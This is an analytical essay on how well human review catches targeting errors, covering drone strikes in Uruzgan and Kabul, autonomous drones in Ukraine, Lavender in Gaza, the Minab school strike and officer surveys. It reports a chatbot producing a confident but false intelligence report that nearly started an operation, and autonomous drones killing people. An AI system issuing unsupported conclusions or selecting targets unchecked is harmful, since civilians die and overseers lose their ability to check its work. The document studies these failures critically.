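At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The camera operator said, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour." The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to call children but not a rifle. He then reported a possible rifle and "two possible children" to the air controller. The screeners' messages, as an intelligence sergeant later read them to the investigators, had not included the word "possible". A few minutes later the crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of a truck, and the pilot reported a "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners.

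When the travelers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. The lead screener was suspicious too, because she had been taught that fighters pray before an attack. That may be true, but dawn prayer is weak evidence that a particular group is about to attack, since devout Muslims pray at dawn whatever they plan to do next.

The most serious omission came after seven o'clock, when the pilot never passed on the lead screener's assessment of where the vehicles were going. Two American jets had flown over by mistake, and the vehicles had turned west, away from Khod. The crew wondered whether the vehicles were circling to attack from another side. The screener wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the soldiers to be flanking them. The intelligence coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. The pilot told the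 air controller that the road was trending back toward the south.

The pilot later defended this as "the most conservative call", meaning the one that best protected the soldiers on the ground. One of the investigators, who had commanded a brigade, had assumed that being conservative meant not firing. In the earlier model of the human check, the two men put different values on k, the number of missed targets that one wrongful strike is worth, and more practice at reading video would not have settled that disagreement.

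At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children, but more than thirty people were traveling, including several women and as many as four children under six. Even the screeners, who were more careful than the crew, had missed much of the group. The air controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The camera operator guessed, again without asking the screeners, that they were adolescents, and the air controller replied that a twelve-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

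Shortly before nine, the helicopter crews fired. They stopped when they saw brightly colored clothes, which suggested women and children. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the travelers' villages counted 23, including boys aged three and four. The US Army paid compensation for 23 deaths.

### Experience on both sides of the mistake

McHale criticized the Predator crew most harshly. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes his finding that evidence that the convoy was not hostile "was ignored or downplayed". His team marked 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target, and 13 in which it had altered the screeners' assessments to fit. The squadron's commander replied that the air controller in Khod had leaned toward a strike before the crew did. Gregory thinks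 McHale and the commander were both right, because the crew adopted an interpretation that others had started and then made it worse.

The people with the most experience on the ground in Afghanistan were also wrong that night, although critics of drone warfare had long argued that crews misread what they saw because they lacked such experience. Someone who had lived there might have known that families set out before dawn on long journeys, or that people pray when they stop. But the Afghan soldiers said that nobody drove down that road at night with lights on unless they were coming to reinforce the Taliban. The air controller believed, from experience, that people in the area who owned vehicles were Taliban or had Taliban support. He also gave less weight to reports of children because he had seen teenagers fight. Each belief had some basis, and together they made it hard to imagine an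 innocent explanation.

Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the special operations task force at Bagram, was on his fourth tour in Afghanistan. He walked into his operations center that morning and asked whether they had dropped yet. His deputy, who had served in the same area, thought the captain was right to wait until the vehicles were in sight. But Benton thought the vehicles were closing in on Khod, so he phoned the subordinate headquarters in Kandahar to press for a strike. The vehicles were moving away. They were about 5.5 kilometers away when the Americans first saw them and about 15 kilometers away when the missiles hit. Benton had not looked at a map, and he had missed a symbol on the video that showed their direction.

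Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer who had arrived in Afghanistan the month before, probably judged the target better than anyone else in Kandahar. He had defended soldiers at courts-martial on his previous tour and had little experience of targeting. He asked how far the vehicles were from the soldiers, looked at the video, and advised that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent. He also reasoned that if a screener could make out a child in such a poor picture, the child must be quite small.

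Cowan had advantages unrelated to talent. He came to the video late, so he had not spent three hours building a theory about it, and his job gave him a definite question to answer. He was later inconsistent about what "imminent" meant. But he knew the relevant targeting guidance, which was the rules of engagement and a commander's directive on civilian casualties, and he applied it correctly without having fought.

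Inexperience did matter elsewhere. The officer on night duty in Kandahar had been in the post for three weeks with little training, and his commander called him "barely adequate". He acknowledged each report from Khod but woke none of the three senior officers who could have helped. The officer who relieved him at 7:35 had led a Special Forces team and had trained for the job for months. He was more ready than Cowan to believe that the travelers were hostile, but he went to get the lawyer. Because he had both combat-arms experience and training for the post, it is unclear which made the difference.

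On Cowan's advice, the staff in Kandahar agreed to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles. The captain in Khod didn't know this. He thought the travelers could reach him in fifteen or twenty minutes, while the commander of the helicopters that attacked them thought it would take at least two hours. The captain said he had told Kandahar that he was about to order the attack. The officer on duty there denied being told and said he would have stopped the attack. The log contains no such message, but it has gaps.

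Bad communication therefore probably did the most damage, since at least two groups had the right answer and it never reached the captain. Better communication might not have been enough, though, because he had already heard about the children and gone on. He also had intercepted radio traffic and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of a coming attack. The pressure to find an enemy is hard to separate from the bad communication, because it explains why the crew filtered the messages. The crew's lack of ground experience seems to be the weakest explanation.

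The Air Force disputed part of McHale's account. Its investigation found that the pilot had been right to report only the vehicles' position and direction, because the captain had the experience and local knowledge to interpret their movements. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if everyone passes on what they know, but here the captain had to judge the movement without hearing that a trained analyst disagreed with him.

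### Choosing and training the crews

In 2010 most of the people who flew drones for the Air Force had been fighter, bomber or cargo pilots, according to the Los Angeles Times. The service had begun to train others, such as computer operators and military police. The public part of McHale's report did not reveal which kind of pilot flew the drone over Uruzgan, so the case can't show whether experience in manned aircraft helps. Simulator studies suggest that people without that experience can handle a drone well, but handling was not the problem over Uruzgan, where the crew kept the camera on the vehicles all morning.

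According to a US Air Force statement (2010), the shortcomings in McHale's report included "experience levels", communication and decision-making in both ground and air units. Most of the remedies involved training. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) describes harder practice scenarios, case studies of past mistakes, and a mobile team to test and train command posts in the field. The command also wanted standard vocabulary. McHale recommended dropping "military-age male", which had come to imply an enemy, and an Army handbook later warned that a word like "flanking" can suggest hostile intent where there is none. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more, but he had no power to discipline the Air Force crew.

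A civilian trainee could learn from these changes as easily as a soldier. They also fit what is known about mistakes in the war in Afghanistan. CNA (2018), a military research organization, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted there. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Many of those who made these mistakes were on the ground or in helicopters, so distance can't fully explain them.

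CNA argues that a human at the trigger is a weak safeguard, and that commanders did better by doing some of the work of protecting civilians earlier. From 2009, NATO forces in Afghanistan paid more attention to civilian risk when planning operations, and studied normal life in an area before entering it. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. Because those forces changed several things at once, it is hard to credit any one of them. The Uruzgan strike also happened after the new policy began, and the captain knew about the policy. But a record of when local families travel might have helped the crew more than another hour of video did.

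Drones may still have endangered civilians more than other aircraft did. Gregory cites a study of military data from 2010 and 2011 in which drone strikes were ten times more likely than strikes by conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Drones and jets often flew different missions, so this is not a fair test of their crews, but it is evidence against the idea that watching a target for a long time makes a strike precise. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* also describes how another Predator pilot at Creech mistakenly killed Americans while searching for Taliban fighters who had ambushed a Marine patrol.

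### Eight hours over Kabul

On August 29, 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, US drones followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and many Afghans at the airport, and US forces had received intelligence about a possible second attack. The team that directed the strike thought the driver was moving explosives for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers he had been loading apparently held water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

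By then US forces had flown armed drones over Afghanistan for almost twenty years, and the team's only job was to find and attack targets of this kind. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss. He recommended assigning someone to argue against a proposed strike.

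The Kabul strike makes it harder to blame the Uruzgan strike on inexperienced crews. Long practice and long observation did not prevent the same sort of error, in which people decide early what a vehicle is and spend the remaining hours confirming it. This suggests that more time helps little when nobody is looking for a reason to stop. It doesn't show that experience is worthless, because nobody knows how many wrong strikes experienced teams had called off.

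### The last stretch of flight

The small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia use take much more manual skill to fly than a Predator. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and steers the drone by hand into a vehicle or trench. Jamming can break the radio link, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends, so the picture tends to fail in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs it to steer.

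After the pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, automatic guidance software keeps the drone on course, even if the link drops. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, calls this the "last mile" and reports that both armies already had it in several models. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) describes drones on both sides that sometimes finish the last seconds of an attack by themselves.

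The reported gains from autonomous guidance are large. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that backs defense technology, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. He expected about 80 percent with AI. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures are rough, and Makarchuk's job was to promote the technology. If the figures are about right, autonomous guidance removes most of the gap between beginner and veteran pilots. It should also shorten training, because pilots normally need weeks to learn to fly without it.

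But a hit rate measures whether the drone struck what the pilot marked, not whether the pilot marked the right thing. The pilot still has to choose the target, and the software may make that harder. A pilot who steers by hand can see the target grow on the screen and turn away at the last moment, while one who marks it from half a kilometer away has to decide from a much smaller image and may have lost the link needed to call off the attack. At the garage in the invented town, such a pilot would have to tell a launcher from a drilling truck before the folded mast was more than a few pixels wide. An army that cuts flying lessons would do well to use some of the time saved to teach pilots to recognize targets.

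Armies have other reasons to remove the pilot entirely. Drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, and a drone that doesn't need a radio link can't be jammed in the usual way.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that fully autonomous drones had killed people two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. It was a one-off test. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

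The humans chose an area and a time. To do that responsibly, they needed to know that everybody in the area was an enemy fighter and would still be one when the drones arrived. An infantry unit holding that part of the front might know this, as might an analyst who had watched the area for weeks, but the engineer who built the drones would not. Even complete information before launch would not show whether a soldier was wounded or tried to surrender after it. The laws of war protect such soldiers, but a drone programmed to hit everything in the area would still attack them.

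The evidence is thin because it comes from one drone maker, speaking to a reporter at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal adds "if true" to its account. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, has told Kramer that Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system, which makes the story more believable but doesn't confirm the deaths. The reported numbers also don't show how well the drones worked, because nobody has said how many of the ten found anything to attack.

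### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian case is better documented. On July 6, 2026, a small Molniya drone, which looks like a model airplane, flew toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killed civilians.

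Ukrainian investigators found that the drones in this and similar attacks had no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. The drones carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted it, so the investigators could see the terrain images it used to navigate and which kinds of objects it was trained to recognize, including propane tanks. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to this gas station and that it then chose its exact target there, most likely the tanks.

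This evidence is good but incomplete. The computer alone proves little, because Russia has used the same model in several types of weapon. The missing antennas and the code are more persuasive, but the public account of them comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts they worked with. Kramer's newspaper photographed computers from two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Other reports, such as Meduza's *NYT* (2026), repeat Kramer's findings without adding independent support. The experts also describe the machine differently. The commander of the city's air defenses said that machines were now deciding to strike, while a drone specialist in Kharkiv called this one a preprogrammed tool that had learned to track specific objects.

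The drone was probably searching for a propane tank when it hit a wall and killed three people nearby. On either description, it did not select people as targets. A pilot with a working link might have flown over the wall, or seen the young woman and turned away. But a pilot who had set out to hit a gas station in a city might also have continued the attack.

The planners needed to know where the gas station was and what a propane tank looks like. To protect civilians, they would also have needed to know who was there at that hour and what would happen if the drone missed. Nothing suggests that they tried to protect civilians and failed for lack of skill. Local air-defense officials say that Russia has been testing these drones on gas pumps, propane tanks, and military recruitment centers. The officials don't know why Russia chose such targets.

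In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) uses the case to argue that the law can't handle such weapons, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He points out that a court needs proof of intent, and that when a drone flies without a link, no one can check afterwards what it detected. This is a serious problem for the test near Bakhmut, where people chose only the area. It is a smaller problem in Zaporizhzhia, because the people who programmed the drone picked the gas station themselves, and an ordinary gas station is a civilian object unless the army is using it.

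## Human review of AI-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in Iran, are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. By official accounts, the software only helped people find targets, and people made the decisions. The drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, struck without anyone approving the final target. When journalists first described Lavender, Fortune (2024) pointed out that much of the coverage of AI in war had been about "Terminator-style" weapons.

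The record of these systems still has some bearing on autonomous weapons because an officer who approves a target from a list does much the same work as an operator in the loop. Both must determine whether a machine's proposal is wrong. If officers who have hours or days approve wrong targets, an operator with twenty seconds and the same information is unlikely to do better. Commanders may also use such a list to decide where to send an autonomous weapon, so any errors in the list would affect where it is sent.

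But these cases can't show how well people stop a weapon that is already selecting its own targets. They also can't show how often review works, because they came to light when something went wrong, and neither army has published how many bad targets its reviewers rejected. Much of the evidence comes from people who spoke anonymously about secret work.

### Twenty seconds per name

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The list held as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list so that the army could attack them at home at night, when their families were there.

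Early in the war, the army gave its officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. It did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had selected someone or to look at the raw intelligence. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source says the human reviewers were often only a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to confirm that the person was male. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 reported a 10 percent error rate for Lavender.

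At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate was the same throughout the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Intelligence work is normally most of the labor in targeting, and the army seems to have left most of that work to the software.

Checking that the target is male makes sense if the army is looking only for men, because any woman on the list must be an error. It also rarely vetoes a correct target, so by the break-even rule for human checks it improves the list. But it can't catch a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a fighter, and most of the errors were probably of that kind. A check can therefore raise total accuracy while preventing almost none of the wrongful attacks.

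Even when the identification is correct, someone has to weigh the expected harm to civilians, which is considerable when an army waits to attack a man until he is home with his family. Knowing that the target is male doesn't help an officer judge that harm. Abraham calls the army's bombing policy "extremely permissive", so an officer who raised concerns about the family might not have stopped the attack.

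In a reply quoted by the AI Incident Database, the Israeli army "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify each identification. It describes the software's output as only advisory, although it had earlier acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

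The two accounts are partly compatible, because the army described its rule that analysts must examine each target independently, while Abraham's source described the practice. An officer with a long list can satisfy that rule by spending 20 seconds on each target. One officer's habits may not have been typical, and the error rate depends on whom the army counts as a fighter. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each file, which intelligence they opened and how many names they rejected would settle most of the dispute.

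If Abraham's account is right, lack of skill was not the main problem. The officers could have looked at the intelligence, but their orders did not require it and the pace discouraged it. The experiment that Schneier describes found that Israeli military personnel do not always defer to software, but its participants presumably had more time and nobody waiting for the next name.

Abraham begins his article with *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book whose pseudonymous author he identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book promises "synergy" between people and artificial intelligence, but a person who only confirms that the target is male doesn't contribute much.

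### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. that Saturday, the first day of the Iranian working week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images that show at least six precise hits inside the base. A seventh missile appears to have hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to the base's northwest corner.

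The Decoder reports that the strike killed about 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent. By either count, the strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to AP (2026).

Within two weeks, a preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. People familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account, and the newspaper attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The missile seems to have hit the building the planners chose, but they had misidentified it.

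The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst later noticed that the site had changed and recorded this with a digital intelligence tool in 2019, by which time the building was a school. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to Los Angeles Times reporting cited by The Decoder. The government had the correction for more than six years, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

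The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps that database. US Central Command, which ran the war, used outdated information from it to produce the strike's coordinates. The New York Times reported in March that investigators did not yet fully understand how this had happened.

One reason may be that few people had been paying attention to this part of the database. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. President Trump then made the navy one of the war's main targets. US forces now needed many naval targets, and the records on them were probably among the least well maintained. A reviewer who knew this history would have had reason to distrust the entry on Minab before looking at any pictures.

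Under military procedure, intelligence officers are expected to verify old entries with recent images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite pictures. In this case even a public picture might have raised doubts, because an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. A play area next to a naval base could belong to housing for sailors' families, so the image alone doesn't prove that the building was a school, but somebody should have found out what it was.

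This took no great skill. The analyst had done it in 2019, and a schoolteacher might have done it from the same image. But somebody had to look at the image, and nothing in the database entry indicated a reason to.

### What Maven contributed

Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US forces used Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose the weapons for them. The American company Palantir supplies Maven, which at the time of the strike included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude worked with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not create targets directly.

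Sources disagree on whether any of this contributed to the strike on the school. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. But by November, Newsweek was describing press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

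The software almost certainly did not create the error, which was years older than the war. A staff working from paper cards could have bombed the same school. But software can make an old error harder to catch, because a staff can assemble a long list quickly while checking each entry still takes about as long as before. It can also give people the impression that somebody has already checked the list. An officer might reasonably assume that a system that combines so many kinds of data would flag an entry that was years out of date, but it can do so only if its developers have given it the relevant dates and a rule for using them. The note from 2019 was in a separate tool, so software that relied on the official database would have missed it too.

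Palantir could therefore be right that its software worked as designed, and officials could still be right that people relied on it too much.

Some coverage has instead focused on how poorly Maven recognizes objects. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The Air Force Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. At those rates, a human check should help a great deal, but the figures are old, and recognition was probably not the problem in Minab. Even perfect recognition of buildings would not have helped if staff took the building's purpose from the database.

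The same problem would arise with an autonomous weapon. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, so no one got the final look at the target that a drone operator gets. A weapon that examined the building on arrival might have noticed the play area, or it might have just matched the walls to a stored picture of the naval facility. The school illustrates why the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, since a building can become a school without looking very different from above.

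### Time and authority

The school building had been in the same place for years, and staff could have checked it long before the war began. The pace of a thousand targets a day does not by itself explain the strike, because time was short only because commanders started the war with a list that nobody had fully re-examined.

According to CNN's sources, people inside the military had asked for that re-examination. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports three sources as saying that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence. The sources believed this contributed directly to the strike. Common Dreams adds that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old, and quotes law professor Adil Haque, who called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable".

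If this is accurate, some reviewers had the skill to see the danger and knew the files were old, but lacked the authority to hold back a target. Officials with that authority might reply that rechecking every entry would have delayed the attack and perhaps lost them the element of surprise. That is a serious consideration at the start of a war. But a naval building that was there in 2015 would still be there a week later, so their reply doesn't explain why they could not have set aside only the fixed targets with the oldest files, at least those next to buildings that civilians might use.

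Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had also "dramatically scaled back" a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). It is impossible to say whether a fully staffed office would have found the school among so many targets, but it would at least have given the warnings another route to a commander. The office was also meant to do the kind of early work on protecting civilians that CNA favors.

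Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require of anyone who plans an attack. The argument seems strong, since it is hard to call a check unfeasible if anyone with an internet connection could have begun it. It would be weaker if the planners had seriously tried to verify the target and the evidence had misled them. The Pentagon has published nothing that would settle whether this happened.

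The formal investigation began in March, and investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. They sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official later said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which needed further examination. But CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had held off on ordering the standard intelligence review that would help establish what happened.

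That month, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had not done so by November 26, according to Newsweek. Until it does, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether an officer reviewed and approved the entry for the school or whether it passed through on a list that no one read line by line. An officer's approval would point to a problem with training or attention, while an unread entry would mean that there was no review to improve.

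### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

Another failure during the same war involved an intelligence report rather than a target list. In the spring of 2026, the report circulated across the US military, wrongly stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, based on four sources.

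According to Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the cargo included material for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out through military channels.

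Officials did not "dig deeper" into the report until armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air, according to the CNN story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation did not go ahead. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

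The second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first. An experienced officer who reads a standard intelligence report assumes that an analyst has weighed the evidence, because until recently writing one required at least some of that work. A chatbot can write in the right format whether or not the conclusion is sound, so each person who received the report could trust a check that nobody had made. If the report had marked the passages a chatbot wrote and linked each claim to its source, a reader could have checked the cargo claim against the manifest in a few minutes.

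The analyst had the relevant information, since the chatbot was working from the manifest and the intercepts. The analyst probably lacked system knowledge, in particular that a chatbot can draw a confident conclusion from evidence that doesn't support it. A short course could teach that, though warnings of this kind had only modest effects in experiments. Or the analyst may have known this but been in a hurry. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports their warning that pressure to work faster could lead analysts to accept a chatbot's conclusions without enough checking.

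More people will soon be in the analyst's position. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, so training on one tool may not prepare an analyst for another.

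The officials who caught the error had advantages that reviewers of a long target list lack. They had only one report to examine, and they had time to examine it because a ship takes days to cross an ocean. The risk of a clash with China gave them an obvious reason to be careful, and one of them had the authority to stop an operation already under way. These conditions would be hard to reproduce for a thousand targets a day, most of which don't look as if they could start a war. The school in Minab, for example, would have looked like an ordinary naval building on the list.

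CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether it posed any threat, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used.

### Whether a combat veteran would have caught the errors

Combat experience would probably not have helped much with any of these errors. A veteran can recognize how a rocket crew behaves, but in Minab the reviewers had to know that an entry was old and compare it with a recent image. Finding out whether a man in Gaza belongs to Hamas requires records and informants, and reviewers could check the claim about the ship against its cargo list. Analysts learn all of this at a desk, and an intelligence analyst noticed the change in Minab.

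The evidence gives less support to the idea that knowledge of the intelligence is enough. A professional analyst working with the original material produced the false report on the ship. According to CNN, people who understood the intelligence gave the right warning before the strike on Minab, but their superiors ignored it. Their targeting knowledge let them see the danger, but they would also have needed authority to stop the attack.

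Combat experience might help a reviewer indirectly, because commanders may listen more readily to someone who has fought than to a civilian who has spent ten years studying satellite images. A seasoned officer may also find it easier to tell a general that the list isn't ready. This is a guess, since none of the accounts from Gaza or Iran compares reviewers who had fought with reviewers who had not. In Kandahar, though, the staff followed the advice of Captain Cowan, a lawyer with little experience of targeting, because judging whether an attack was lawful was his job. An army could give analysts similar authority by letting them suspend any target whose file has passed a certain age until someone has checked the site again. The analyst in 2019 could then have taken the school off the list without persuading anyone.

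## What soldiers, officers and the public say

Nobody has yet compared how veterans and equally trained non-veterans supervise an autonomous weapon, so much of the debate relies on surveys and personal testimony. These show what people believe, but not how well they would do the job. According to Defense One (2026), 87.7 percent of West Point cadets saw strong benefits in AI, compared with 72.5 percent of the public. The cadets were nonetheless less than half as likely as the public to follow a machine's mistaken advice, and they worried more about AI's dangers.

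### American officers and cadets

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust a new military technology that used AI. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers in October 2023. Each imagined a large war against a strong enemy and rated nine versions of the technology. The versions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much it did by itself and how many civilians died. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

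The officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. They also trusted manually operated systems less than shared ones. Both averages are above the neutral point of 0.5, so the officers did not reject autonomy outright, but they were warier of it in strikes.

Precision affected trust about as much as human control did. Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for the highest level. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". If a weapon is right 95 percent of the time, the break-even rule for human checks implies that a supervisor must be 19 times as likely to veto a wrong target as a right one to raise total accuracy. The expert in the earlier example could barely meet this requirement, and the novice could not. The officer may therefore have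 chosen a threshold near the point where only very good supervisors still improve accuracy, though the remark suggests that the officer also cared about accountability.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell by 0.31 between the lowest and highest numbers of deaths, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. That comparison partly reflects how wide a range of deaths Lushenko chose. He also told the officers how many people would die, which no commander knows beforehand. In a real war, an officer might want human control mainly because it seems likely to prevent deaths. These officers still preferred some human control when told the number of deaths, so they apparently valued it for other reasons too, or didn't quite believe the figures.

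Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but his scenario described US Army forces using a technology in a war and did not mention strategy. His Modern War Institute article on the same survey, *Trust but Verify*, applies the results to the battlefield, which seems closer to the scenario the officers read.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment that month, in which officers read about AI that made battlefield or strategic decisions under human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a scenario that specified neither. Trust was 18.8 percent below the baseline when a machine oversaw strategic decisions and 10.5 percent below when a human did. On the battlefield, officers supported AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it.

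Lushenko suspects that officers feel obliged to support weapons their leaders want. If so, some might also approve a machine's targets despite private doubts, which would make their review a weak safeguard. But distrust could lead other officers to check each target more carefully, and a survey can't show which would happen.

Lushenko's surveys provide little evidence about combat experience. Many of the officers in the second experiment had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones, but he compared them by education and beliefs, not by whether they had fought. More educated officers trusted the technology less. In the first experiment he found only limited differences between ranks, though with a sample of about 100 mostly senior officers, he could easily have missed a larger one.

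The clearest difference was between senior officers and cadets. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the first survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

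Perhaps experience teaches officers the consequences of misidentifying a target. But the officers were also older, held higher rank and had more to lose if a weapon they had approved went wrong. Youth alone may not explain the gap either, since Lushenko cites research in which people of the cadets' generation were skeptical of AI. Lushenko, Sparrow and Adam Henschke discuss the difference between generations in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, where Henschke, a philosopher, points out that whether people trust a machine and whether it deserves their trust are separate questions. The cadets might be too trusting, or the officers too suspicious.

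### Officers elsewhere

Officers in Finland also strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks if humans stayed involved in decisions. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on the country's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, 69 percent of those they invited. They describe the officers' position as keeping a human on the loop, but many officers wrote that a person should have the last word, particularly on lethal force, which would put the human in the loop.

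Some comments were more permissive. One suggestion was that AI could give orders to autonomous machines but not to soldiers. Another was that it could issue an order as well as a human when there was practically no alternative. Many officers would rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if they understood how the system worked and had seen it perform reliably.

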